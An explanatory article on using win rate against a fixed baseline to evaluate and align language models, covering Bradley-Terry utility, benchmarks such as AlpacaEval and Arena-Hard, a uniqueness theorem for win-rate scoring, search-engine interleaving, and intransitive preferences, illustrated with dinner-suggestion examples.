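# Win rate against a fixed baseline as an objective for aligning language models, and what it says about user satisfaction

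## Win rates, baselines and latent utility

Developers usually adjust a language model after its initial training so that its responses suit the people who use it. Researchers call this adjustment alignment, and they often measure its success by the win rate against a fixed baseline. A judge compares two responses to the same request, one from the adjusted model and one from a baseline that stays the same throughout the test, and picks the better one. The win rate is the probability that the judge picks the adjusted model's response. Developers use win rates to rank models, and some methods optimize the win rate directly by favoring the responses most likely to win.

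*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt "What should I cook for dinner tonight?" in its experiments. Suppose an unmodified model suggests roast chicken, and a personalised system suggests a lentil curry because this user seldom eats meat. The user compares the two suggestions ten times over a few weeks, prefers the curry seven times and the chicken twice, and once finds them equally good. The usual convention counts a tie as half a win, which gives the curry 7.5 wins out of 10, a win rate of 75%. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) follows this convention, converting each verdict to 0, 0.5 or 1 and taking the mean. Leaving the tie out would give 7 out of 9, or 78%. Ten judgments give only a rough estimate of the true probability,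 with a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

The prompt, x, is the text that the user submits, and a response, y, is a complete reply to it. The model generates a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities it assigned to the tokens in that response. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to each prompt. Researchers call this distribution a policy and write it π(y | x).

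Software generates a response by using these probabilities to choose each token. Normally it draws tokens at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likelier ones. At temperature zero, it takes the most probable token at every step. This is called greedy decoding, and the result, the greedy response, is a convenient baseline because the same prompt yields the same response each time.

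The greedy response may not be the most probable one, though. Suppose a model, asked to name a cat, begins with "Captain" with probability 0.6 and "Lady" with probability 0.4. After "Captain", it gives three surnames probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3; after "Lady", it always continues with "Grey". Greedy decoding picks "Captain" and produces a name with probability 0.24, while "Lady Grey" has probability 0.4.

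The judge is whoever states which response is better: the user, a paid annotator or another language model. With the user as judge and b as the baseline response, the win rate of y is

w(y) = P(user prefers y to b | x) + ½ · P(user finds them equally good | x).

Pădurean and colleagues define win rate this way for one user and one prompt, without the term for ties. Their baseline b is the greedy response, which the system generates before asking the user anything. Their method, UserAlign, searches for the response with the highest win rate. Reinforcement learning uses "baseline" for something different, a value that the training procedure subtracts from rewards to reduce the variance of its updates.

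### What researchers compare with

The definition doesn't specify the baseline b. Researchers have used four kinds: responses written by humans, stored outputs from one particular model, fresh samples from the model before it was adjusted, and a single fixed response to each prompt, such as the one produced by greedy decoding.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used a human-written baseline. The researchers trained models at OpenAI to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit, and paid labellers compared each model's summary with the one the post's author had written. A model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), trained on earlier human comparisons, won 61% of the time. A model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the authors' summaries, won 43%. Both models generated summaries at temperature zero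 because that had produced better results than random sampling, so the greedy response here was tested against the baseline rather than used as the baseline. The labellers were contractors trained to apply the researchers' standard, not the people who would read the summaries. They agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, and AlpacaEval, a benchmark from Stanford, does without them. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes its design. The benchmark has 805 instructions, meant to represent what people typed into the web demonstration of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. For each instruction, a judge model compares a response from the baseline model with one from the model under test, presented in random order, and outputs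 a probability that the tested model's response is better. The win rate is the mean of these probabilities, expressed as a percentage. It is easy to interpret because a model scores 50% against itself, and swapping the two models' roles changes the score to 100% minus the old one. The baseline was at first OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Version 2.0 replaced it with GPT-4 Turbo, which also became the default judge (*Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*, 2024).

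Arena-Hard has the same structure with harder prompts. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models' answers. They sorted the prompts into about 4,000 topics and had GPT-4 Turbo check each prompt for seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for expert knowledge. Then they discarded the low scorers and drew two prompts from each of 250 topics. The baseline responses come from GPT-4-0314, the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The judge model first writes its own answer, then rates the pair on a five-point scale, with a strong preference for one response at each end. It rates every pair in both orders, in case it favours the response in a particular position, so 500 prompts produce 1,000 judgments for each model. Version 2.0 of the benchmark,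 which Don-Yehiya and colleagues used, has 500 mostly technical prompts and another 250 for creative writing.

Giving clear verdicts on a five-point scale more weight than narrow ones may separate models better, but the score is then no longer the probability that the judge prefers the model's response. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper on the voting site, describes a forerunner with 350 prompts and GPT-3.5 Turbo as the baseline, in which a clear win or loss counted three times. Under that rule, a model with one clear win and two narrow losses would score three out of five, or 60%, although the judge preferred its response in only one of three comparisons. Li and colleagues also penalise heavy losses more than slight ones.

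Stored baselines also stay in use for years. *JudgeArena* (2026), a software framework for running these benchmarks, still supplies ready-made responses from gpt-4-1106-preview, a version of GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023.

An outside model is a sensible baseline for a leaderboard, but comparing the trained model with the model it started from better shows what the training achieved. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) makes both comparisons, one with GPT-4 and one with the model before preference training, with answers sampled at temperature 0.7. When the baseline is a fresh sample from the starting policy, it varies from draw to draw, and the win rate averages over the draws. Suppose the starting policy suggests chicken 50% of the time, pasta 30% and risotto 20%, and the user would prefer the curry to these with probabilities 0.75,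 0.6 and 0.4. The curry's win rate against the starting policy is then 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.635, or about 64%. Against the greedy response, the chicken, it remains 75%.

Researchers still compare models with their own earlier versions. In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) trained four small models on ranked responses, then compared each with its earlier version on the AlpacaEval instructions, using GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. Models trained with one variant of their method won between 55% and 95% of comparisons. The earlier versions had not been trained to follow instructions, which makes the 95% less impressive. One model trained with a rival method won 49%, which over 805 prompts is indistinguishable from no change.

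Win rate also depends on the question the judge is asked, so a model can have more than one win rate against the same baseline. Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, simulated a population in which half the users supplied preferences for helpful responses and half for harmless ones. GPT-4o compared the personalised models with a frozen baseline, once for each quality. With ten users and the larger of two models, their method won 73% of the comparisons on helpfulness and 96% on harmlessness.

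Not every comparison with a greedy response produces a win rate. *REAR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a model generate several responses and select the one that best fits a preference the user has stated. It compares this method with greedy decoding of the same model by average benchmark score. On one test of explicit preferences, the method scored 77.7 and greedy decoding scored 67.0. That 10.7-point gain could come from slight improvements on most prompts or large ones on a few, which would produce quite different win rates.

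### Latent utility and the Bradley-Terry model

A win rate compares two responses. To say that one response is the best of many, researchers assume that there is a number U(y) for how much the user values response y to the prompt. This number is called latent utility because nobody observes it, and researchers have to infer it from the user's choices. The simplest assumption is that the user always picks the response with the higher utility, and Haldar and colleagues adopt it in the theoretical part of their paper. Every win rate is then 0%, 50% or 100%, so the user in the dinner example could not have preferred the curry on seven occasions and the chicken on two.

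The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, leaves room for such inconsistency. It makes the probability of a choice depend on how far apart the two utilities are:

P(user prefers y to b | x) = σ(U(y) − U(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. It turns a difference in utility into a probability of preference. Researchers who study learning from preferences often call an increasing function that does this a link function, though statisticians use that name for its inverse. Other curves would also work, but the logistic function is the standard choice in work on language models.

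| Utility of y minus utility of the baseline response | Win rate of y | Odds that y wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 |
| 4 | 98% | 55 to 1 |

Each additional unit of utility multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72, and the utility difference is the natural logarithm of the odds. The curry's 75% means odds of 3 to 1, and the logarithm of 3 is about 1.1, so on this model the user values the curry about 1.1 units more than the chicken. Further gains in utility raise the win rate less as it nears 100%. The first two units of advantage add 38 percentage points, and the next two add only 10. If the user had preferred the curry all ten times, no finite utility difference would have fitted the data best, because the curve approaches 100% without reaching it. The formula also doesn't cover ties, so researchers add the convention that a tie counts as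 half a win.

The formula depends only on the difference between the utilities. If the chicken has utility 2.0 and the curry 3.1, adding 100 to both leaves the difference at 1.1 and the win rate at 75%. The added constant can vary from prompt to prompt without changing any win rate, so comparing responses to the same prompt cannot show whether a user valued tonight's dinner suggestion more than yesterday's travel advice.

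Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model, a network that estimates latent utility, on pairs of summaries by minimising −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where r is the network's output. The loss is small when the preferred summary scores well above the other. After training, they shifted all outputs so that the human-written summaries had an average score of zero. This changed no predicted preference, because predicted preferences depend only on differences in r.

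AlpacaEval's correction for length uses the same algebra. Judge models tend to favour long responses, so Dubois and colleagues estimate what the win rate would be if both responses were equally long. Their logistic function contains three terms, which depend on the difference between the two models, the difference in length, and the difficulty of the instruction. They fit these terms to past judgments, then set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate. Because every model on the leaderboard faces the same baseline, they can fold the baseline's parameters into those of the tested model.

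Multiplying the utilities, unlike shifting them, changes win rates. If every utility doubles, a difference of 1 becomes 2 and a win rate of 73% becomes 88%. The unit of utility therefore measures how strongly the user values one response over another relative to how erratically the user chooses. Win rates don't determine the zero point, however. Suppose zero stands for a dinner that is barely worth cooking. A win rate of 75% fits a user who values the chicken at 2.0 and the curry at 3.1, but it fits equally well a user who values them at −5.0 and −3.9 and thinks neither is worth cooking.

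## Why researchers compare with a baseline instead of scoring each response

Researchers often compare responses with a baseline, even though scoring each response separately could in principle show whether a user thinks a suggested dinner is worth cooking. They have several reasons, some better than others.

### What choices reveal about a reward

The best-known alignment method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model to earn a high average reward, an estimate of latent utility. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, object that this average may have no definite meaning. They assume that a user prefers one response to another exactly when its reward is higher. The user's choices then reveal only the order of the rewards. Any increasing transformation of the rewards would lead to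 the same choices but could change which model has the higher average.

Suppose a user always prefers curry to chicken and chicken to toast. One system always suggests chicken. Another suggests curry half the time and toast the other half.

| Measure | Always chicken | Half curry, half toast |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward if toast = 0, chicken = 2, curry = 3 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Average reward if toast = 0, chicken = 1, curry = 3 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
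| Win rate against a model that suggests toast and chicken equally often | 75% | 62.5% |
| Win rate against a model that suggests chicken and curry equally often | 25% | 37.5% |

Both sets of rewards fit every choice this user could make, but which system is better on average depends on which set is correct. Each win rate is the same either way, which is why Gui and colleagues evaluate an aligned model by its win rate against samples from the model before alignment.

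In the last two rows, changing the baseline reverses the order of the two systems, just as changing the rewards did. The algebra in the same paper explains why. Ignoring ties, a response's win rate is the share of the baseline model's responses that have a lower reward, so a policy's win rate is itself an average reward, measured in percentiles of the baseline. The researcher has replaced an unknown scale with one that depends on the baseline, which is still an improvement because anyone can see which baseline the researcher used. Using a single greedy response as the baseline gives a much cruder scale. If the user always prefers the response with the higher reward, every response better than the greedy one has a win rate of 100%, so the win rate can't distinguish a slightly better dinner from the best one available.

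The argument is weaker for users who waver, because how often they choose a response carries information about how much they value it. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, note that average reward is equivalent to a kind of win rate under the Bradley-Terry model. In that model, the log odds that the user prefers y to b are U(y) − U(b). Averaging over the policy's responses and the baseline's gives the policy's average utility minus the baseline's. The baseline's average is the same for every policy, so average log odds and average utility rank policies identically. Average reward therefore has a definite meaning if the Bradley-Terry model is right.

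The logistic model may not be correct. If a user prefers A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.7, the model implies that the user prefers A to C with probability 0.778, but real users' choices may not match this. Replacing the logistic function with another link function also changes the utilities. With the logistic function, a win rate of 99% implies a utility difference 4.2 times as large as a win rate of 75% does. With the cumulative normal curve, which statisticians also use to model choices, it is only 3.4 times as large. So the identification argument is decisive when researchers know only which response the user prefers. When they also know how often the user prefers it, the strength of the argument depends on how much they trust the link function.

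Gui and colleagues also concede that win rate is the wrong measure when rewards have an absolute scale, since a small win and a large win should then count differently. Suppose a program books flights for a user who cares only about price. Compared with the user's usual booking, it saves €1 on nine trips out of ten and costs €100 more on the tenth. Its win rate is 90%, but the user loses an average of €9.10 per trip. Prices and error counts have an absolute scale, while a user's liking for a dinner suggestion has no obvious one. When researchers have only binary choices, Gui and colleagues regard win rate as the natural measure, though they leave open whether anyone could show that it is the best.

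### The uniqueness theorem

Zhang and Ranganath ask which rules for scoring a policy respect the preference data, and they offer a proof that only a form of win rate does.

A scoring rule φ takes a policy π, a distribution p of prompts and a distribution μ of baseline responses, which they call the anchor, and returns a number. It may also use the judge's preference probabilities. They impose two requirements on it. Preference-consistency deals with the simplest case, where there is one prompt x, the policy always responds with y, and the baseline response is always b. The score must then be

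φ = h(P(y ≻ b | x)),

where ≻ means "is preferred to" and h is some strictly increasing function. The score doesn't have to equal the preference probability, but it has to rise when the probability rises.

Prevalence-consistency deals with mixtures. It requires the score to weight each case by how often it occurs, and it has a part for responses, a part for prompts and a part for baseline responses. For any a between 0 and 1:

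- **Responses:** φ(aπ₁ + (1 − a)π₂, p, μ) = aφ(π₁, p, μ) + (1 − a)φ(π₂, p, μ)
- **Prompts:** φ(π, ap₁ + (1 − a)p₂, μ) = aφ(π, p₁, μ) + (1 − a)φ(π, p₂, μ)
- **Baseline responses:** φ(π, p, aμ₁ + (1 − a)μ₂) = aφ(π, p, μ₁) + (1 − a)φ(π, p, μ₂)

If a system follows one policy on 30% of occasions and another on 70%, for instance, its score must be 0.3 times the score of the one plus 0.7 times the score of the other. The theorem is that a rule meets all these requirements if and only if it has the form

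φ(π, p, μ) = E[h(P(y ≻ b | x))],

where E is the average over prompts drawn from p, responses drawn from π and baseline responses drawn from μ. Zhang and Ranganath call this the h-win rate. When h leaves the probability unchanged, it is the ordinary win rate.

The proof breaks every distribution down into single cases. Suppose a system suggests curry 80% of the time and an omelette 20% of the time, and we compare it with the starting model from the earlier example, which suggests chicken, pasta or risotto. The condition on responses splits the system's score into 0.8 times the score for always suggesting curry plus 0.2 times the score for always suggesting the omelette. The condition on baseline responses then splits each of these scores into three, one for each dinner the starting model suggests. This gives six pairs of single dinners, and preference-consistency requires each pair's score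 to be h applied to its preference probability. The system's score must therefore be the weighted sum of these six scores. The curry's win rate against the starting model was 0.635. If the omelette's is 0.46 and h leaves probabilities unchanged, the system scores 0.8 × 0.635 + 0.2 × 0.46 = 0.60. With several prompts, the condition on prompts also splits the score by prompt.

The result follows directly from the requirements, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Preference-consistency is hard to give up, because without it a policy could score well by always giving the response that the judge likes less. The conditions on mixtures are more open to question. The one on prompts, for example, rules out scoring a system by its worst result. Suppose one system wins 95% of comparisons on recipes and 21% on food allergies, and another wins 57% on both. If the two kinds of prompt are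 equally common, the first system scores higher, 58% to 57%, but a developer worried about allergic users might reasonably choose the second.

The condition on responses rules out any credit for variety. If two dinners have the same win rate, a system that alternates between them scores exactly the same as one that suggests the same dinner every night. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) starts from a premise that conflicts with this condition. It treats alignment as learning an ideal distribution of responses, π*, and assumes that users prefer one response to another according to how probable each is under π*. In the simplest version,

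P(y ≻ z | x) = π*(y | x) / (π*(y | x) + π*(z | x)).

If the ideal model suggests curry 60% of the time and chicken 40%, users prefer the curry in 60% of direct comparisons. The system with the highest win rate always suggests curry. On the ideal-distribution view, that system has failed because it never suggests chicken. The paper measures failure by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how far one probability distribution is from another. By this measure, always suggesting curry and always suggesting chicken are both infinitely far from the ideal, but mixing them 60 to 40 matches it exactly. A rule that scores a mixture by averaging the scores of its parts could not give that result.

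This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only evaluations that assume nothing beyond the preference data. An ideal distribution is a further assumption, and not obviously a good one. Someone who picks the curry in 60% of comparisons may want curry on 60% of evenings, or may want it every evening and be a little unsure when asked. Comparisons between single suggestions could give the same results in either case.

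Even if all the requirements hold, the researcher still has to choose h, the baseline distribution and the judge. The choice of h can reverse a ranking, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one ranking over the other. Suppose one model wins 75% of comparisons on every prompt, while another wins 99% on half the prompts and 50% on the rest. The first model has the higher ordinary win rate, 75% to 74.5%. But if h is the log odds, the second model scores higher, 2.30 to 1.10.

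Zhang and Ranganath tested whether h matters in training as well. They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters to win against its starting version, using the probability itself, its logarithm or its log odds as h. They also varied the method of estimating preferences and the strength of the KL penalty, which discourages moving the model's output distribution away from that of the starting model. On a dataset of conversations from Anthropic, ordinary win rates ranged from 34% to 70%, so some runs made the model worse than its starting version. No choice of h was consistently best. The amount by which a run reduced its training loss predicted its final win rate much better than the choice of h did. This suggests that, with current methods, optimization is difficult enough to hide any difference h makes.

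The baseline distribution matters, as the dinner table example showed, although under the Bradley-Terry model changing it, or h, doesn't change which policy is best. The preference probabilities in the theorem can come from anyone, not necessarily the people who use the model. In these experiments they came from a judge model that the researchers had trained, which both labelled the training data and scored the results. The theorem supports the claim that an evaluation using only pairwise preferences and weighting cases by their frequency has to be an average of this form. That is narrower than the claim in the paper's subtitle, that "everything should be understood through win rate".

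### The cost of comparing many models

Comparing every pair among M models takes M(M − 1)/2 pairings, while using one of the models as a baseline for the rest takes only M − 1. For 22 models, that is 21 pairings instead of 231. With 500 prompts and each pair judged in both orders, as in Arena-Hard, the judge makes 21,000 judgments instead of 231,000. Adding a twenty-third model takes one new pairing instead of 22.

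This is a good argument for a single baseline over a full tournament, but not over scoring each response. Scoring all 22 models individually on the same prompts would take 22 sets of scores, about as many as the baseline needs. A tournament can also be incomplete. Chatbot Arena estimates Bradley-Terry scores from votes on many pairs of models, without needing the same number of votes for each pair.

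Using a baseline also saves fewer judgments than the count of pairings suggests, because comparing two models through a third is less precise than comparing them directly. Suppose two models win 60% and 55% of comparisons against the baseline, with 500 independent judgments for each. The gap of 5 percentage points has a standard error of about 3.1 points, so it is 1.6 standard errors from zero, which is weak evidence that one model is better. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the better model would win about 55% of direct comparisons with the other. With 500 direct judgments, half as many in total, that result would be about 2.3 standard errors from an even split, which is stronger evidence. A leaderboard with dozens of entries still needs fewer judgments with a baseline, but a developer choosing between two finalists should compare them with each other.

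### The greedy response as a control

When the baseline is the unmodified model's greedy response, and the user would otherwise have received that response, the comparison also measures what the modification changed for that user. Clinical trials compare a drug with the usual treatment for a similar reason. UserAlign makes this kind of comparison between a personalised response and the greedy one. A score of 8 out of 10 for the personalised response alone wouldn't show whether personalisation had helped, because the greedy response might also have scored 8.

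The argument doesn't justify the baselines in AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. Someone who uses a small open model wouldn't otherwise have received a stored answer from GPT-4. It also fails if the unmodified system would have drawn its response at random, as chat systems often do. The difference can be large. In the dinner example, the user preferred the curry to the chicken, the pasta and the risotto with probabilities 0.75, 0.6 and 0.4. The Bradley-Terry model then implies that the user prefers pasta to chicken with probability 0.67 and risotto to chicken with probability 0.82. The unmodified model suggests these dinners with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so when it samples at random, its win rate against its own greedy response, the chicken, is

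0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.67 + 0.2 × 0.82 ≈ 0.61.

If a developer trained this model, sampled from it at random and reported a 61% win rate against the greedy response, the training may have achieved nothing, because random sampling accounts for the whole gain. Developers can avoid this problem by using the same decoding method for the trained model and the baseline, or by reporting the unmodified model's win rate alongside the new one.

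Even against the right control, a win rate measures only the effect on preference. Gui and colleagues compared several training methods at win rates of about 85% against the starting model. Their own method had little effect on response length, while the other methods needed responses nearly twice as long to reach a comparable win rate.

### Evidence from search engines

Researchers also have empirical evidence that a paired comparison can detect differences that separate scores miss. Much of it comes from web search, where engineers have to decide which of two ranking methods serves users better and can usually observe only clicks.

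Filip Radlinski, Madhu Kurup and Thorsten Joachims tested this in 2008 on the search engine of arXiv.org, an online archive of scientific papers. They compared its ranking with versions they had deliberately made worse, so they knew in advance which of two rankings was better. They first tried eight absolute measures of behaviour, including how many results users clicked, how often they reworded a query and how often they left without clicking anything. With the traffic they had, none of the eight reliably reflected the known differences. They then tried two paired tests adapted from sensory analysis, the field that runs taste tests, and both gave accurate and consistent results.

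The paired tests used interleaving, which merges two rankings into one list. In one version, each round adds the highest paper from each ranking that isn't already in the list, and a coin toss decides which ranking goes first. Suppose ranking A lists papers 1, 2 and 3, and ranking B lists papers 2, 4 and 1. If A goes first in the first round, the list starts with paper 1 from A and paper 2 from B. If B goes first in the second round, paper 4 from B comes next, followed by paper 3 from A. The user sees papers 1, 2, 4 and 3 without knowing which ranking supplied which. If the user clicks on papers 2 and 4, ranking B wins that search.

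Part of the advantage comes from having the same person respond to both systems. Some people click on far more results than others, however good the ranking is. Suppose users' average numbers of clicks have a variance of 9, and each user's clicks vary from search to search with a variance of 1. If n users try one system and another n try the other, the difference between the two averages has a variance of 2 × (9 + 1)/n = 20/n. If n users each try both systems, their habits cancel and the variance is 2/n. The separate groups would need 20 times as many users in total to match that precision.

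Later work confirmed the result on other systems. *Comparing the Sensitivity of Information Retrieval Metrics* (Radlinski and Craswell, 2010) checked interleaving against scores based on people's judgments of each result's relevance. Interleaving agreed most closely with a score that gives extra credit for relevant results near the top of the list, so the clicks were tracking something close to what assessors meant by quality. *Large-scale validation and analysis of interleaved search evaluation* (2012) added evidence from two commercial search engines and showed that learning how much credit to give each click makes interleaving even more sensitive.

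Amazon and Airbnb have since measured interleaving's advantage over A/B tests, in which separate groups of users see different systems. *Debiased balanced interleaving at Amazon Search* describes ten experiments in which interleaving was 60 times as sensitive as A/B testing, and the two methods' results were highly correlated. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (2025) reports that sensitivity improved by a factor of up to 100, depending on the method and the measure. Both companies were evaluating their own methods, but their results agree with the earlier academic work.

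Language model evaluations have only part of this advantage. When one judge compares two responses to the same prompt, the judge's general strictness and the difficulty of the prompt cancel out, as users' clicking habits do in the search experiments. But the people in those experiments were searching for something they needed, and their clicks were a by-product. A hired annotator or a judge model has no such need, so even a precise comparison measures that judge's preference. Reading two long answers also takes much more effort than scanning a list of links.

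*Interleaved online testing in large scale systems*, also from Amazon, cautions that interleaving measures how users behave when both systems are present, so its raw results can't directly rank more than two systems. A fixed baseline avoids this problem because every model is compared with the same opponent. The resulting ranking is trustworthy only if models that do better against the baseline would also beat the lower-ranked models head to head.

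## When the highest win rate identifies the response of highest utility

For a single user and a single prompt, there is a simple condition under which a fixed baseline ranks responses correctly. Suppose each response y has a utility U(y), and the user's choices between y and the baseline response b follow the rule

w(y) = P(user prefers y to b | x) = F(U(y) − U(b)),

where F is any strictly increasing function. The Bradley-Terry model is the case where F is the logistic function. The response with the highest win rate is then the response with the highest utility, whichever response serves as the baseline.

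If two responses y and z satisfy U(y) > U(z), then subtracting U(b) from both sides gives U(y) − U(b) > U(z) − U(b), and w(y) > w(z) because F is strictly increasing. If the utilities are equal, so are the win rates. Win rate therefore puts all responses in the same order as utility, so the response with the highest win rate also has the highest utility. Changing the baseline changes every difference by the same amount, which doesn't affect the order.

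The dinner example shows this in numbers. With the chicken's utility set at zero, the probabilities used earlier imply the following:

| Response | Utility | Win rate against chicken | Win rate against pasta | Win rate against risotto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 0 | 50% | 33% | 18% |
| Pasta | 0.69 | 67% | 50% | 31% |
| Curry | 1.10 | 75% | 60% | 40% |
| Risotto | 1.50 | 82% | 69% | 50% |

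The risotto has the highest win rate in every column, even the last, where that rate is only 50% because the risotto is being compared with itself. A developer who finds that no response beats the greedy one more than half the time should keep the greedy one.

The developer doesn't need to know F. A different link function changes the inferred utilities, but not which response has the highest one.

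### What the proof assumes

The proof has four premises:

- The user has one utility for each response, and it stays the same from one comparison to the next.
- The probability of a win depends only on the difference between the two utilities, through the same F for every response.
- F is strictly increasing, so any gain in utility raises the win rate.
- All comparisons concern one prompt, one user and one context, and the user is the judge.

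If a user always chooses the response with higher utility, F is not strictly increasing, and the highest win rate no longer identifies the best response. The result also assumes a single user. Users with different tastes do not share one U, so the response with the highest win rate may be worse on average than another.

No utilities can represent cyclic preferences. Suppose a user is choosing between a soup that takes 20 minutes to cook, a curry that takes 30 and a roast that takes 40, and the slower dishes taste better. If two cooking times differ by more than 15 minutes, the user picks the quicker dish, and otherwise the tastier one. The user follows this rule in 80% of comparisons, and so prefers the curry to the soup, the roast to the curry, and the soup to the roast, each with probability 0.8. The soup's utility would have to be both lower and higher than the roast's. The dish with the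 highest win rate is the curry if the baseline is the soup, the roast if the baseline is the curry, and the soup if the baseline is the roast.

*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a statistical review, describes the same mechanism: objects have several aspects, and different aspects prevail in different comparisons. Psychologists disagree about how often individuals have cyclic preferences. Amos Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, argued that when a person's majority choices form a cycle, inconsistency alone can't explain it. *Transitivity of preferences*, a later reply, reconsiders his data and more than 20 other studies and concludes that there is no unambiguous evidence of cyclic preferences. It argues, among other things, that a cycle in choice frequencies doesn't prove that the person ever held such preferences. Suppose that on a third of evenings the user ranks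 the dishes roast, curry, soup; on another third curry, soup, roast; and on the rest soup, roast, curry. Each evening's ranking is consistent, yet over many evenings the roast beats the curry, the curry beats the soup and the soup beats the roast, each two-thirds of the time.

That may make the user's choices rational. But if the developer averages over evenings, the response with the highest win rate still depends on the baseline, because the user's utilities changed from one evening to the next.

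### When the baseline affects what the judge notices

A baseline can produce a misleading ranking even when preferences aren't cyclic. If every baseline produces the same ranking, the user's choices must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose the user prefers A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.8. With B as the baseline, A wins 60% of the time and B would win 50% against itself, so A ranks above B. For A to rank above B with C as the baseline too, A must beat C more than 80% of the time. Two weaker conditions don't guarantee this. Moderate transitivity requires only that A beat C more than 60% of the time, and weak transitivity requires only at least 50%.

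Real choices often violate strong transitivity but usually satisfy the moderate and weak versions, according to a review cited in *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023). The paper also gives an old example of a child who can't choose between a bicycle and a pony. The child is then offered a second bicycle, identical except that it has a bell, and prefers it to the plain one but still can't choose between it and the pony. If the plain bicycle is the baseline, the bicycle with the bell wins every time and the pony wins half the time, although the child likes the two about equally.

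Soltani, De Martino and Camerer found the same pattern in an experiment with 21 students at Caltech. For each student, they constructed a low-risk and a high-risk lottery that the student chose equally often. They then offered each of these against other lotteries. He and Natenzon report the results, which look like this when the other lottery is treated as the baseline:

| Baseline | Win rate of the low-risk lottery | Win rate of the high-risk lottery |
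|---|---|---|
| A slightly worse version of the low-risk lottery | 96% | 67% |
| A slightly better version of the low-risk lottery | 5% | 22% |

The students liked the two lotteries equally, but the low-risk lottery's win rate was 29 points higher than the high-risk lottery's against one baseline and 17 points lower against the other. Both baselines resembled the low-risk lottery, so the students could easily see whether it was better or worse than each one. The high-risk lottery was harder to compare with the baselines, and the choices were closer to an even split.

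He and Natenzon describe such choices with a model in which the probability of preferring y to z is

P(user prefers y to z) = F((U(y) − U(z)) / d(y, z)),

where d measures how different the two options are. They prove that choices fit some model of this form exactly when they satisfy moderate transitivity. In this model, the highest win rate can pick the wrong response. Suppose the baseline is roast chicken. Adding a lemon sauce raises its utility by 0.5, and the distance between the two chicken dishes is 0.25, so the lemon chicken's win rate is the logistic function of 2, or 88%. The curry is 1.1 units better than the plain chicken but at a distance of 1, so its win rate is 75%. If the curry is also at a distance of 1 from the lemon chicken, the user prefers the curry to it 65% of the time, yet a developer maximising win rate would serve the lemon chicken.

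This could easily happen with a greedy baseline, because responses sampled from the same model often resemble the greedy one. In an example pool of dinner suggestions that Pădurean and colleagues print, nine of the first ten are chicken dishes, and two of those are identical word for word. In He and Natenzon's model, a win rate above 50% still means that the response is better than the baseline, because dividing a difference by a distance doesn't change its sign. If all the candidates are equally unlike the baseline, d is the same for each, and the original proof applies again.

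Other models of choice allow preferences to violate strong transitivity. Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, propose that people compare two items only on the features in which they differ most. They cite a study of how compact people think electoral districts look. Everyone judged district A more compact than district B, and 67% judged B more compact than C, but only 70% judged A more compact than C. Strong transitivity would require the last figure to be at least as high as each of the first two, and so to be 100%.

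Suppose a user scores dinners for taste and health and values both equally. The baseline, chicken, scores 2 for taste and 2 for health, a steak scores 5 and 1, and a fish dish scores 3 and 4. Overall, the fish is 3 points better than the chicken and the steak is 2 points better, so if the user weighs both features, the fish has a win rate of 95% and the steak 88%. Now suppose the user notices only the feature that differs most from the chicken. For the steak that is taste, which is 3 points better, and for the fish it is health, which is 2 points better. The steak now wins 95% of the time and the fish 88%. If the steak also cost far more than the chicken, but the difference in price mattered less to the user than the difference in taste, the steak could be worse than the chicken overall and still win 95% of the time.

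Bower and Balzano address this by estimating how much each feature matters from comparisons of many different pairs, which requires knowing the features and the rule that determines which ones people notice. A single baseline makes this harder. For example, if no candidate differs from the chicken mainly in price, the comparisons contain no information about how much the user cares about price. A simpler check is to repeat the evaluation with a second, dissimilar baseline. If the order of the leading responses changes by more than chance would explain, the premises don't hold for this user.

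### All baselines and all increasing h

When the Bradley-Terry model does hold, Zhang and Ranganath prove a more general version of the equivalence. Their Proposition 4.1 concerns the h-win rate, which is the average of an increasing function h of the preference probability. For any strictly increasing h and any distribution of baseline responses, the policies that maximize the h-win rate are those that give only responses of the highest reward.

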